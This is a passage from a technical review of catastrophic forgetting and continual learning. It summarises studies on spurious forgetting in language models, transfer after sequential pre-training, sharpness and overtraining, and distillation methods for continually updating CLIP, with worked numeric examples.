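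They then retrained the model for one epoch on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. It scored about 96%, even after all the training on new people. One person's birthday gives no clue to another's, so the retraining could not have taught the model the facts it was tested on. The retraining must have restored the model's ability to use facts still in its weights.

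Zheng and colleagues call this "spurious forgetting". Keeping the model's bottom layers fixed while it learned about the new people raised accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, while the best of the other methods reached 22%. They trained their model to answer questions, whereas Cossu and colleagues continued pre-training on raw text, so the 96% does not directly apply to continued pre-training.

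### When recoverable forgetting becomes permanent

A model can sometimes recover forgotten facts without being trained on the old examples again. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. Each group had its own lists of possible hometowns, employers and other details. They then trained the model on new people whose details came only from B's lists. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered as this training continued, and later declined slowly and permanently.

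They explain this by splitting the change in the model's scores into two parts. Let $z_a(t)$ be the scores that the model gives to the possible answers for old fact $a$ after $t$ steps. Then

$$z_a(t) = z_a(0) + v_a(t) + c(t).$$

The shared part, $c(t)$, is the average change across all group A facts of the same kind, such as hometowns, and $v_a(t)$ is the remaining change for that particular fact.

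Suppose the right hometown, Boston, scores 5, while Denver, also on A's list, scores 3 and Lagos, from B's list, scores 2. If the shared change $c(t)$ adds 4 to Lagos, the model answers Lagos, but Boston still outscores Denver, and subtracting $c(t)$ restores the right answer. If $v_a(t)$ instead lowers Boston to 2.5, Denver outscores it, and subtracting $c(t)$ doesn't help. In the experiment, subtracting $c(t)$ removed the collapse and left only the slow decline.

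Palit and colleagues also taught new facts to OLMo 2 1B, a language model pre-trained on real text. Recall of its old facts collapsed. It later recovered when the new facts were about invented people, but not when they linked real products to their manufacturers. In both cases, removing the single strongest direction from each weight update restored recall of most of the old facts, though it also lowered recall of the new ones. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit supplied no old facts, so the model must still have stored them.

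Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small transformer on English and French and then on English alone. The model almost stopped producing French well before 100 steps, but its internal representations of French began to deteriorate only after about 100. It recovered French immediately if French text returned before then, but relearned it much less readily afterward.

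Their experiments with an artificial grammar suggest why a model stops producing old outputs before it loses the representations behind them. With learning rate $\eta$, a consistent push from the training data moves a weight by about $\eta t$ after $t$ steps, while random noise in the updates moves it by about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The push suppresses the old outputs, and the noise more slowly degrades the representations. Halving the learning rate therefore doubles the time until the outputs disappear but quadruples the time until the representations degrade. A penalty that pulled the weights towards their pre-trained values delayed or prevented the loss of representations.

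The later data in these experiments covered only part of what the model had already learned. Text from a new domain also gives the model new material to learn, and the model's existing representations may not last as long.

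## Does a longer stream give a better starting point for new tasks?

Cossu and colleagues showed that an updated model can remain nearly as good a starting point for old tasks as it was before. In *Continual Learners are Incremental Model Generalizers*, Yoon, Hwang and Cao (2023) asked whether a model that has trained on more chunks learns new tasks better.

They divided ImageNet's 1,000 classes into ten tasks of 100 classes each, pre-trained models on nine of the tasks in sequence, and held out the other one. They used only 10% of each task's images (about 12,800) for pre-training, but all of them (about 128,000) for fine-tuning and linear probes.

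Yoon and colleagues compared supervised classification with two self-supervised methods, SimSiam and SimMIM. SimSiam, like BYOL, matches altered copies of an image without using negative examples, although they call it contrastive. SimMIM is a masked-image method like MAE. The table shows percent accuracy on the first task for models with no protection against forgetting. The scores after one chunk are calculated from the final scores and the changes that Yoon and colleagues report.

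| Pre-training | Fine-tuned, after 1 chunk | Fine-tuned, after 9 chunks | Linear probe, after 1 chunk | Linear probe, after 9 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 65.0 | 71.9 | 39.6 | 33.7 |
| SimSiam | 57.2 | 64.4 | 9.5 | 17.1 |
| SimMIM | 59.9 | 73.2 | 12.7 | 17.5 |

After training on the extra chunks, the supervised model scored 6.0 points lower on the linear probe but 6.9 points higher with fine-tuning. The self-supervised models improved on both tests. SimMIM gained the most with fine-tuning, at 13.3 points, but its frozen features remained poor. Someone who could train only a linear classifier would do better with the supervised model, even after its drop on the linear probe.

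Fine-tuned accuracy on the held-out task rose over the sequence with all three kinds of pre-training, and masked-image training again ended with the highest accuracy. Supervised training again did best on the linear probe for this task. Masked-image training also had the highest fine-tuned accuracy when Yoon and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-100 with three different task orders.

Combining masked-image training with a replay method called LUMP produced the largest gain on the first ImageNet task, 21.3 points. Most of the extra gain over masked-image training alone came from starting lower. After one chunk, the model scored 53.8% with LUMP and 59.9% without it, and the LUMP model finished only 1.9 points ahead.

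### General and class-specific features

Yoon and colleagues think that a model keeps accumulating general features, such as edges and textures, while it loses the features that separate the classes of an old task. That would explain why the two tests give conflicting results, since fine-tuning can rebuild the lost features, and does so more easily when the general ones are good.

Their main evidence comes from attention. In a vision transformer, each attention head lets an image patch draw information from other patches, with weights that add up to 1. The attention distance is the weighted average distance to those patches. A head that puts 80% of its weight on a patch 16 pixels away and 20% on one 160 pixels away has a distance of $0.8 \times 16 + 0.2 \times 160 = 44.8$ pixels. Short distances suggest that the head responds to local detail, while long distances suggest that it combines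 information from across the image.

During supervised and SimSiam training, attention became more local in the lower layers and more global in the upper ones. With SimMIM, almost every layer had a mix of short and long attention distances, which became more varied as training continued. Yoon and colleagues take the global attention in the upper layers as a sign that a model has specialised in its pre-training classes.

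This evidence is indirect, because attention distance measures how far away a model attends, not how useful its features are across tasks. Yoon and colleagues also interpret attention inconsistently, linking local attention to general features when they explain these measurements but describing global attention as general elsewhere.

They also froze either the two lowest or the two deepest layers after the first task and continued training the rest. Both choices clearly reduced the supervised model's gain on the held-out task but made little difference in a masked-image model. If general features accumulated mainly in the lower layers, freezing the deepest two should have had little effect on the supervised model's gain. Both ends of that network evidently contribute to the gain, but the test doesn't show what kind of features they learn.

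Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct test in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*. They trained a supervised network on 19 tasks of five classes each, taken from a smaller version of ImageNet, and then trained another network on the same sequence with one task left out. Immediately after the sixth task, the network that had trained on it scored 13.2 points higher on a linear probe for that task than the network that had skipped it. By the end of the sequence, the difference was only 1.0 point. Nearly everything the first network retained that was useful for the sixth task could therefore also be learned from the other tasks.

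This supports the idea that shared features last and specific ones fade. It also means that a small drop on a linear probe can hide a large loss. Hess and colleagues therefore divide the accuracy a network loses on a task by the accuracy it gained while training on that task:

$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{\text{accuracy just after the task} - \text{accuracy later}}{\text{accuracy just after the task} - \text{accuracy just before it}}.$$

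Suppose a linear probe scores 70% before the network trains on a task, 84% just after and 71% several tasks later. The network has lost 13 of the 14 points it gained. In their experiments, networks lost nearly all of what they had gained on each task, except for the first few tasks in the sequence.

Fine-tuning can damage general features, which matters if the fine-tuned model is the starting point for another task. Yoon and colleagues designed GLobal Attention Discretization (GLAD) to limit this damage. It adds a small trainable adapter to the attention in each layer, so that the adapter can do much of the adjusting to the current task. An extra loss term encourages the heads within a layer to differ in how widely they spread their attention, and keeps the average spread low. The next task starts from the main network without the adapter or the old classifier.

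To test GLAD, they pre-trained models on five tasks and then fine-tuned them on four more in turn, using all the labelled images. After each of the four, they fine-tuned a copy on the held-out task. These are the accuracies:

| Initial pre-training | After 1 fine-tuning task | After 4 | After 4, with GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 64.6 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| SimMIM | 68.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| MAE | 42.2 | 71.2 | 74.3 |

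GLAD added between 1.2 and 3.1 points by the end but used some extra memory and computation. The three extra tasks added far more, between 11.8 and 29.0 points without GLAD.

### More chunks also mean more training

These results compare early checkpoints with later ones. By the ninth chunk, a model had trained on nine times as many images and received nine times as many updates as after the first. A transformer trained on only 12,800 images still has a lot to learn, so almost any further training on photographs might have improved it.

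Yoon and colleagues did not train a joint model on the same images, but they did fine-tune a model pre-trained on all of ImageNet, which reached 87.5% on the first task. That model had seen every image in each class, rather than a tenth of them, as well as the held-out classes.

A fair control would use the same network and the same number of updates. For supervised training, 60 passes over 12,800 images in batches of 128 come to 6,000 updates per chunk, or 54,000 for all nine. One control model should be trained for 54,000 updates on the nine chunks mixed together, to show how much performance is lost by learning them in sequence. Another should be trained for 54,000 updates on the first chunk alone. If the sequential model beat this second control on the held-out task, the new images must have helped, not just the extra updates.

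Other experiments suggest that learning in sequence does reduce performance. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) split datasets at random into two equal parts and presented them to networks one after the other. These networks generalised worse than networks trained from fresh weights on the same data, even though the two parts had the same distribution. Hu and colleagues found the same for supervised encoders on their instance-incremental stream.

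Joint training is an imperfect control for forgetting. Hess and colleagues point out that a jointly trained classifier has to distinguish each class from many more alternatives, which can improve its features regardless of forgetting. They instead saved a copy of the sequential network after every task, joined the copies' outputs for each image into one vector, and trained a linear classifier on these vectors. The copies had learned in exactly the same way as the sequential network, but together they preserved any features it later lost.

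Between the end of the first task and the end of the sequence, accuracy on a held-out task improved by 27.4% for the collection of copies and by 9.3% for the sequential network alone. The collection kept its advantage after Hess and colleagues compressed its longer vectors to control for their size. The longer stream therefore helped the sequential network, but forgetting prevented about two thirds of the possible improvement. This comparison used linear probes, so fine-tuning the whole network might recover some of that loss.

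### Do models that forget less transfer better?

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, compared training methods that cause different amounts of forgetting. They trained image classifiers on six streams, using plain sequential training, several forms of replay and other methods. After each task, they trained a linear probe on a copy of the network, using a few labelled images per class from the next task. Using a copy kept this test separate from the continual training, where measures against forgetting can hold back learning of the new task.

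Networks that forgot less generally did better on new tasks. With five labelled images per class and networks trained from random weights, the rank correlation between retention and transfer was 0.92 on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, and 0.85 on ImageNet split into 100. The correlation was only 0.30, and not statistically significant, on a version of CIFAR-100 in which every task had one class from each of 20 broad groups.

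Yoon and colleagues contrast these few-shot probes with their own full fine-tuning. The choice of test explains why their supervised model seemed both to decline and to improve on the first task. It can't fully explain why their results differ from those of Chen and colleagues, who also fine-tuned whole networks on the few labelled images and still found that networks that forgot less usually transferred better.

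The two studies also make different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues follow each method along a stream, while Chen and colleagues compare methods on the same stream. If plain training raised accuracy on a new task from 50% to 60% over a stream, and replay raised it to 66%, the longer stream would have helped with both methods, and reducing forgetting through replay would have helped further.

Yoon and colleagues' data can't really test the second effect, because their methods for reducing forgetting hardly helped the supervised model. Its linear-probe score on the first task fell by 6.2 points with a penalty on weight change, 5.9 with a replay method, and 6.0 with neither. Yoon and colleagues also fine-tuned on about 1,280 images per class, whereas Chen and colleagues used at most 100, and a model fine-tuned on more labelled data relies less on what it retained.

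The evidence from Chen and colleagues has a problem too. The two methods that tended to forget least also trained on all the data from earlier tasks, so their features may have transferred better because the training data was more varied, not because retention itself helps.

Hess and colleagues' results show that a method can preserve old knowledge in a form that is of little use to other tasks. PackNet, which reserves separate weights for each task, forgot nothing, but its accuracy on the held-out task was only 19.5 points above that of an untrained network. Plain sequential training gained 24.9 points, and Learning without Forgetting gained 32.1.

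Performance on new tasks also depends on which knowledge a model keeps. When Chen and colleagues started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet, the method that transferred best trained a new classifier on each task before updating the whole network. It forgot more of the stream than some other methods but kept more of its ImageNet accuracy. For a model with broad pre-training, losing some of what it learned from the latest chunks may matter less than losing what it learned before them.

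Continued training can also give better results on few-shot tests. In *Towards a General Framework for Continual Learning with Pre-training*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) taught pre-trained transformers eight tasks in sequence and then tested them on classes from later tasks. One version of their method kept the main network frozen, and the other updated it with LoRA, which adds a small trainable matrix to existing weights.

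The updated network outperformed the frozen one in all 12 comparisons, by 2.0 to 17.1 percentage points. On one collection of 200 classes, it chose correctly among five new classes 67.0% of the time when given one labelled image of each, compared with 49.9% for the frozen network. The new classes came from the same collections as the old ones, so a network tested on unfamiliar birds had often just been trained on other birds. Gains were smaller, at 4.8 to 9.5 points, when the stream mixed birds with cars. Wang and colleagues report results only after all eight tasks, so we don't know whether eight tasks gave a better starting point than four.

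### When longer pre-training makes fine-tuning worse

There is evidence that longer pre-training can harm language models. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, the model kept improving as pre-training continued. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on instruction-following than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on a set of science questions. It performed about as well as a checkpoint pre-trained on 1.5 trillion. They call this "catastrophic overtraining". A seven-billion-parameter model did not show this decline up to 3 trillion tokens.

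To find the cause, Springer and colleagues pre-trained much smaller models on between 4 and 128 billion tokens. They added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary web text. Both the noise and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate did more damage to models that had received more pre-training.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, describe this damage with an approximation. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, the loss on the original data rises by about

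$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature, or sharpness, of that loss in the direction of the move. This is the same idea as the wide and narrow minima in Hu and colleagues' explanation of forgetting.

As an invented example, suppose longer pre-training lowers the loss from 3.00 to 2.95 but raises $\kappa$ from 4 to 10. If $\|\Delta\|^2$ is 0.02, fine-tuning adds 0.04 to the loss of the first model and 0.10 to that of the second. They end at 3.04 and 3.05, so the extra pre-training makes the result worse. If fine-tuning moves the weights only half as far, the increases are 0.01 and 0.025, and the longer-trained model still has the lower loss. But a smaller move may not be enough to learn the new task.

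Springer and colleagues tested this trade-off using the best learning rate for each new task. As pre-training grew longer, performance on the original web text after fine-tuning eventually declined for four of the six tasks, while performance on the new task itself declined for only two. Yoon and colleagues measured only accuracy on the task they fine-tuned for, so they would have missed most of this damage.

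The amount of training also differed greatly. OLMo-1B had received about 3,000 tokens per parameter, while a common recommendation for the best use of compute is about 20. The vision transformers had trained on only about 115,000 images by the end of their stream. They were probably still gaining a lot from further training and were far from the point where any extra sensitivity could outweigh those gains.

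The number of tokens may not be the direct cause. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, estimated the sharpness of two language models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pre-training and then decayed. Sharpness was flat during the constant phase and rose steeply during the decay, and in one of the models, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same time. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove causation. The final learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero in all their small models and the longer-trained ones were still more sensitive. However, the longer-trained models also spent more steps at low learning rates.

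Changes to pre-training can reduce the problem. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher and so favours flat regions. They pre-trained models with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned them on code. When the models performed equally well on code, the loss on the original data had risen by about 0.1 with this method and by 0.5 with the standard optimizer. The benefit remained when they compared models with equal pre-training loss, so it wasn't simply a result of the models being less trained.

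The method roughly doubles the compute needed for training, but it also works when applied only near the end. Watts and colleagues took a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it with the method on another 50 billion. After fine-tuning on mathematics, it forgot 31% less than a model given the same extra training with the standard optimizer.

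## Distillation from the previous model to update CLIP

Hu and colleagues found that image encoders trained without labels lose little when trained sequentially on streaming data. CLIP also trains without labels, but it has two encoders, and an image must still match its caption after both have changed. Ni, Wei and colleagues (2023) found in *Continual Vision-Language Representation Learning with Off-Diagonal Information* that sequential training damages this match much more than it damages the image encoder.

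They trained a small CLIP model on COCO, a collection of about 80,000 captioned photographs, and then on five random chunks of Flickr30K, a similar collection of about 30,000. The model then ranked all the test captions for each test image, and R@1 is the percentage of images for which a correct caption came first. On COCO, R@1 fell from 14.7% to 6.2%, while a jointly trained model reached 16.1%. The ImageNet accuracy of a linear probe on the image encoder fell only from 30.1% to 28.1%. The image vectors had kept most of their information but no longer matched the text vectors.

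### How the encoders drift apart

CLIP scales every vector to length 1, so only its direction matters. Ni and colleagues describe two kinds of drift. In intra-modal rotation, all the vectors from one encoder turn together, and their arrangement changes only slightly. In inter-modal deviation, the image vectors and text vectors turn differently.

A two-dimensional example shows why the second kind is the harmful one. Suppose two images point at 0° and 40°, as do their captions. An update rotates the images by 10°, to 10° and 50°, and the captions by 35°, to 35° and 75°. The two images are still 40° apart, and so are the two captions, but the second image is now closer to the first caption (15°) than to its own (25°).

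Ni and colleagues measured rotation by comparing each COCO test vector with its earlier direction. Over the whole stream, about 99% of both image and text vectors turned by more than 30°. The angles between vectors from the same encoder changed much less, by at most 10° for 74% of image pairs and 87% of caption pairs.

Their evidence for deviation is that image and text vectors turned by different amounts. During the first Flickr30K chunk, 72.5% of image vectors turned by more than 30°, but only 23.8% of text vectors did. This suggests deviation but doesn't prove it, because a single rotation of the whole space can move some vectors further than others. They also tested for deviation more directly, using pairs that the model had previously matched correctly. By the end of the stream, the angle between image and caption had changed by more than 10° in about a third of these pairs.

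### Turning similarities into a loss

*Continual Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) defines forgetting as a change in the similarities between old images and old texts. A developer without the old data can't measure that change, so distillation uses new data as a substitute. A frozen copy of the old model and the model in training both compute image-text similarities for each new batch, and the loss penalizes differences between the two sets.

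Let $s^{\text{old}}_{ij}$ and $s^{\text{new}}_{ij}$ be the two models' similarities between image $i$ and text $j$. As in CLIP's own loss, a softmax turns each row into probabilities:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{s^{\text{old}}_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s^{\text{old}}_{ik}/\tau}},\qquad q_{ij}=\frac{e^{s^{\text{new}}_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s^{\text{new}}_{ik}/\tau}}.$$

CLIP's loss for image $i$, $-\log q_{ii}$, is a cross-entropy whose target is 1 for the image's own caption and 0 for all the others. Distillation replaces that target with the old model's probabilities, which gives $-\sum_j p_{ij}\log q_{ij}$. This is lowest when $q$ equals $p$. Subtracting its lowest value, so that perfect agreement costs nothing, gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

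$$D_i=\sum_j p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

The same calculation on the columns compares the models' probability distributions over images for each text. *Stabilizing the Modality Gap* (2025) averages the row divergences and the column divergences separately, then adds the two averages. The full training loss is $L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda L_{\text{distil}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

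Here is an invented batch of four pairs. Where an update changes a similarity, the table shows the old and new values.

| | "a mug" | "a bowl" | "a car" | "a van" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug photo | 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Bowl photo | 0.3 → 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.3 |
| Car photo | 0.1 → 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 → 0.1 |
| Van photo | 0.1 | 0.1 → 0.3 | 0.3 → 0.1 | 0.5 |

With $\tau=0.1$, the old probabilities for the mug photo are 0.853, 0.115, 0.016 and 0.016. The new ones are 0.853, 0.016, 0.115 and 0.016. CLIP's loss is 0.16 both before and after, because each photo still matches its own caption equally well. The divergence for the mug photo is

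$$0.115\log\frac{0.115}{0.016}+0.016\log\frac{0.016}{0.115}\approx 0.20.$$

Every other row and column gives the same value, so the distillation loss is 0.40.

The diagonal entries measure only how well each photo matches its own caption. The off-diagonal entries show that the old model placed mugs near bowls and cars near vans, and that the update disrupted this arrangement. Distilling the off-diagonal entries can therefore preserve some of the old model's knowledge even when the batch contains none of its training images.

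### Mod-X

Mod-X, a method by Ni and colleagues, uses the last checkpoint as the old model. Its name stands for "maintain off-diagonal information-matrix", although the loss covers whole rows of image-caption similarities, including the diagonal. If the old model ranks a wrong caption first for an image, Mod-X replaces that row of old similarities with the new model's own row. The divergence between the two rows is then zero, so Mod-X distils only the rows in which the old model ranked the right caption first.

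They tested it on three main streams. In the first, the model trained on COCO continued training on Flickr30K. In the second, OpenAI's CLIP continued training on about 90,000 product images in five random chunks. In the third, they trained a model from scratch on ten random chunks of CC12M, a web collection from which they could still download about 10 million pairs. The table gives R@1 for retrieving captions from images.

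| Stream | Test | Before the stream | Sequential | Mod-X | All data at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr30K | COCO | 14.7 | 6.2 | 14.5 | 16.1 |
| Flickr30K | Flickr30K | 16.9 | 20.6 | 27.9 | 30.1 |
| Products | COCO | 50.1 | 36.8 | 47.1 | 39.8 |
| Products | Flickr30K | 77.7 | 63.4 | 73.1 | 64.5 |
| Products | Products | 11.3 | 16.6 | 20.1 | 23.5 |
| CC12M | COCO | – | 17.4 | 22.1 | 34.4 |
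| CC12M | Flickr30K | – | 35.5 | 40.4 | 58.0 |

For the product stream, the last column shows results from fine-tuning CLIP on all the products together. Ni and colleagues did this because true joint training would have required OpenAI's original data, which was unavailable. This fine-tuning also caused forgetting.

On the first stream, Mod-X almost eliminated the loss of performance on COCO and did much better than sequential training on Flickr30K. Part of the Flickr30K gain probably also comes from retention, because the test covers material from all five chunks and the sequential model could forget the early ones. EWC, which penalizes weight change, left COCO at 6.1% and raised Flickr30K only to 22.2%.

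Mod-X did less well on CC12M, where it closed only about a quarter of the gap between sequential and joint training, even though the chunks had the same distribution. The first old model in this stream had trained on just a million pairs, so it probably had less worth preserving than OpenAI's CLIP did. Mod-X did improve the encoders as well as their alignment. A linear probe on ImageNet scored 41.6% with Mod-X, compared with 35.1% for sequential training and 47.3% for joint training.

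The strength of the penalty also matters. On the first stream, halving it from the value Ni and colleagues chose lowered R@1 on COCO from 14.5% to 11.6%. Raising it 50% above that value barely improved R@1 on COCO and lowered it on Flickr30K from 27.9% to 25.5%.

### Distilling on random words

When a developer fine-tunes CLIP on a labelled task rather than continuing its pre-training, the only texts in training are the names of the task's classes. Applying Learning without Forgetting to those names protects the image vectors' similarity to a few texts but leaves the rest of CLIP's vocabulary largely unprotected.

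*Don't Stop Learning* (Ding, Liu et al., 2022) addresses this with VR-LwF (Learning without Forgetting via Replayed Vocabulary). For each batch, the method makes 100 strings of ten random words from CLIP's vocabulary. The old and new models each calculate how likely every image is to match each string, and the loss penalises differences between the two models' probabilities. If an image vector's similarities to many varied texts have to stay the same, the vector can't turn far relative to the text vectors.

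The strings don't form sentences, but CLIP depends surprisingly little on word order. When Ding and colleagues shuffled the words in COCO captions, the original CLIP's R@1 for finding captions fell from 69.3% to 54.1%, still far above chance.

They fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP to classify nearly 600,000 cropped pictures of 80 kinds of object. They then tested it on those classes, on 351 ImageNet classes without further training, and on finding captions in COCO. These are the results in percent when they updated both encoders:

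| Method | 80 trained classes | ImageNet, zero-shot | Caption R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 25.4 | 62.6 | 69.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.2 | 44.2 | 32.5 |
| LwF | 74.4 | 58.8 | 62.3 |
| VR-LwF | 72.8 | 62.0 | 68.3 |

VR-LwF kept nearly all of CLIP's general ability and lost less than two points on the trained classes. Its advantage over LwF on those classes appeared when Ding and colleagues trained CLIP on them in eight successive groups of ten. Average accuracy at the end was 58.0% with VR-LwF, 52.7% with LwF and 67.3% with joint fine-tuning. Using real captions instead of random words did not consistently improve results.

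These experiments show that VR-LwF can protect CLIP during fine-tuning on tasks. They don't test continued pre-training on a stream of captioned images, where random strings might add less because each batch already contains varied text. *Generative Negative Text Replay for Continual Vision-Language Pretraining* (2022) introduces IncCLIP for that setting, and also uses artificial texts in the distillation loss.

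### Adding relations within each encoder

In *CTP*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) built a stream whose chunks differ more from one another. It contains about a million product images with descriptions, divided into nine industries such as food, clothing and electronics. Their model has an image encoder and a text encoder like CLIP's, plus a fusion encoder that combines an image with its text to predict masked words.

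After sequential training, average recall for matching images with text was 56.9%, compared with 80.1% for joint training. When the researchers used the fusion encoder's output to find products of the same class, the scores were almost equal, at 62.2 and 63.8. This supports Ni and colleagues' finding that the alignment between encoders is especially fragile. Zhu and colleagues suggest that masked prediction also benefits from a fixed vocabulary, which keeps its targets consistent across chunks.

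The CTP method distils the image-text similarities in both directions and penalizes changes in the similarities between images and between texts. It excludes each item's similarity to itself, which is always 1 and would dominate the probabilities.

CTP also trains the model to agree with a third, slowly changing model. With $\theta_{\text{last}}$ the weights of the last checkpoint and $\theta$ the current weights, each step updates the third model's weights, $\theta_c$, by

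$$\theta_c\leftarrow 0.9\,\theta_c+0.05\,\theta_{\text{last}}+0.05\,\theta.$$

If the current weights stopped changing, the third model's weights would settle halfway between them and the last checkpoint. The third model therefore continues to incorporate old knowledge, whereas an ordinary running average would converge to the current weights.

| Method | Average recall (%) | Training time (hours) |
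|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 56.9 | 3.4 |
| LwF | 59.9 | 4.0 |
| CTP | 64.9 | 4.0 |
| Replay | 66.6 | 4.4 |
| CTP with replay | 70.6 | 4.7 |
| Joint | 80.1 | – |

Most of CTP's improvement came from distilling image-text similarities, which alone raised recall to 62.5%. Adding the third model raised it to 64.4%, and using the relations within each encoder added the last half point. Replaying 10,000 stored pairs, about 1% of the data, worked better than CTP alone, and combining the two worked best.

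The extra forward pass through the old model increases the compute for each step by as much as a third, because a backward pass usually takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. In Zhu and colleagues' runs, LwF and CTP both took 18% longer than sequential training. A developer with a fixed compute budget could instead use that compute to train on more new or replayed data. Garg and colleagues tested this alternative on a longer stream.

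### When the old model is wrong

Distillation can also pass the old model's mistakes on to the new one. Mod-X avoids some of these mistakes by dropping every row in which the old model chose the wrong caption. In *Continual Vision-Language Retrieval via Dynamic Knowledge Rectification*, Cui, Peng and colleagues (2024) object that this also discards useful information about how the image relates to the other captions.

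Their method corrects the row instead. Suppose the old model gives an image's own caption a probability of 0.3 and two other captions 0.6 and 0.1. If the new model also gets the match wrong, the method sets the first value to 1 and divides all three by their new total, 1.7. The target becomes 0.59, 0.35 and 0.06. The right caption now has the highest probability, and the second caption is still six times as probable as the third. If the new model gets the match right, the method scales the other entries according to the new model's confidence.

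Both methods can detect an old model's errors only by checking the matched caption. They would miss the error if the model correctly matched a mug photo with "a mug" but wrongly placed it closer to cars than to bowls, because the training data pairs each photo with a caption but doesn't specify how similar the photo should be to the others.

Even a correct old model can hold back learning if it is less confident than the new data warrants. For a single row, CLIP's loss and the distillation loss together are lowest when

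$$q_{ij}=\frac{y_{ij}+\lambda p_{ij}}{1+\lambda},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 for the matched caption and 0 for the others. If the old model gives the right caption a probability of 0.6, the best value for the new model is 0.8 when $\lambda=1$ and only 0.62 when $\lambda=20$.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *C-CLIP*, observed such a conflict between the two losses when they fine-tuned CLIP on Flickr30K. Mod-X and EWC both improved retrieval on Flickr30K but badly damaged zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet. C-CLIP instead trains small LoRA matrices and merges them into the main weights after each dataset. It also passes the new model's vectors through a small extra network, and a contrastive loss pulls the results towards the old model's vectors for the same image-caption pair and away from its vectors for other pairs. The new vectors have to remain related to the old ones but don't have to reproduce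 their similarities.

Across eight captioned datasets, including artworks, cartoons and clothing, C-CLIP matched or exceeded full fine-tuning on the new data and largely preserved ImageNet accuracy. LoRA alone also reduced forgetting, so the new loss does not account for all of this retention.

Choosing which old model to distill from involves another trade-off. The last checkpoint contains what the model learned earlier in the stream, but also any damage from earlier updates, while the original CLIP avoids that damage but hasn't been trained on the stream. *Stabilizing the Modality Gap* uses the original model and compares similarities on 1,000 reference images from ImageNet. *Multi-Stage Knowledge Integration of Vision-Language Models for Continual Learning* (2024) found that neither model was sufficient as the only teacher.

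### What new data can't protect

Distilling from the previous model on a new chunk of data protects old knowledge only to the extent that the new images and texts draw on it. For example, product photographs may reveal a lot about how the old model represents furniture but little about how it represents wild birds. This may be why Mod-X preserved retrieval on everyday photographs in Ni and colleagues' tests but did not preserve ImageNet accuracy in Liu and colleagues' tests.

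*Continual Learning with Vision-Language Models via Semantic-Geometry Preservation* (2026) compared sources of distillation data in a class-incremental test on CIFAR-100. Distilling on new-task images raised final accuracy by 1.5 points but lowered accuracy on new classes by 2.8. A small set of real old images worked better, raising final accuracy by 7.0 points and lowering accuracy on new classes by 0.8. Synthetic old images lowered final accuracy by 3.5 points.

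The problem is greater when new images look nothing like the old ones. *Continual Retinal Vision-Language Pre-training upon Incremental Imaging Modalities* (Yao, Wu et al., 2025) trains a model on three kinds of eye image in turn: colour photographs, angiograms made with a fluorescent dye, and cross-sections of the retina. It uses Mod-X's form of distillation, with its replacement of wrong rows, and replays a small set of representative old pairs.

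After all three stages, average accuracy on the colour photographs was 51.6% with distillation alone, 65.6% with replay alone and 72.3% with both. An old model that was never trained on a type of scan will probably match few scans of that type correctly, so Mod-X's rule leaves little to distil. Replay supplies images that the old model can match correctly, which may be why the two methods worked better together.

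## Replaying generated negative texts: IncCLIP

Replaying stored pairs gives CLIP old images to match with their captions and old captions to use as negatives for new images, but a small memory supplies few of either. *Generative Negative Text Replay for Continual Vision-Language Pretraining* (Yan, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduced IncCLIP, a method for continual pre-training on captioned images. IncCLIP keeps a memory of real pairs and generates extra texts that serve only as negatives.

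Earlier replay methods for classifiers usually generated images of old classes and trained on them as if they were real. Yan and colleagues avoided this because generated examples differ from real ones, and a model trained on them as positives can learn their flaws. For example, a model trained to match a garbled caption to a photo of a heron learns that garbled text describes herons. IncCLIP uses generated texts as negatives instead, so the model learns only that the caption doesn't describe that photo, which is true however garbled it is. A negative is harmful if it happens to describe the photo well, so IncCLIP limits how similar its generated texts can be to the images.

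### Making a text that is wrong but plausible

IncCLIP generates texts by model inversion, which holds a trained model's weights fixed and adjusts an input until the model's output meets some target. For each training batch, it does the following:

1. Sample a set of image-caption pairs from the memory.
2. Choose two of the captions at random and blend them. The text encoder represents each caption as a sequence of token embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words or pieces of words. With $e_i$ and $e_j$ the two sequences and $\beta$ a random number between 0 and 1, the blend is $\beta e_i + (1-\beta)e_j$.
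3. Calculate the blend's cosine similarity to each sampled image.
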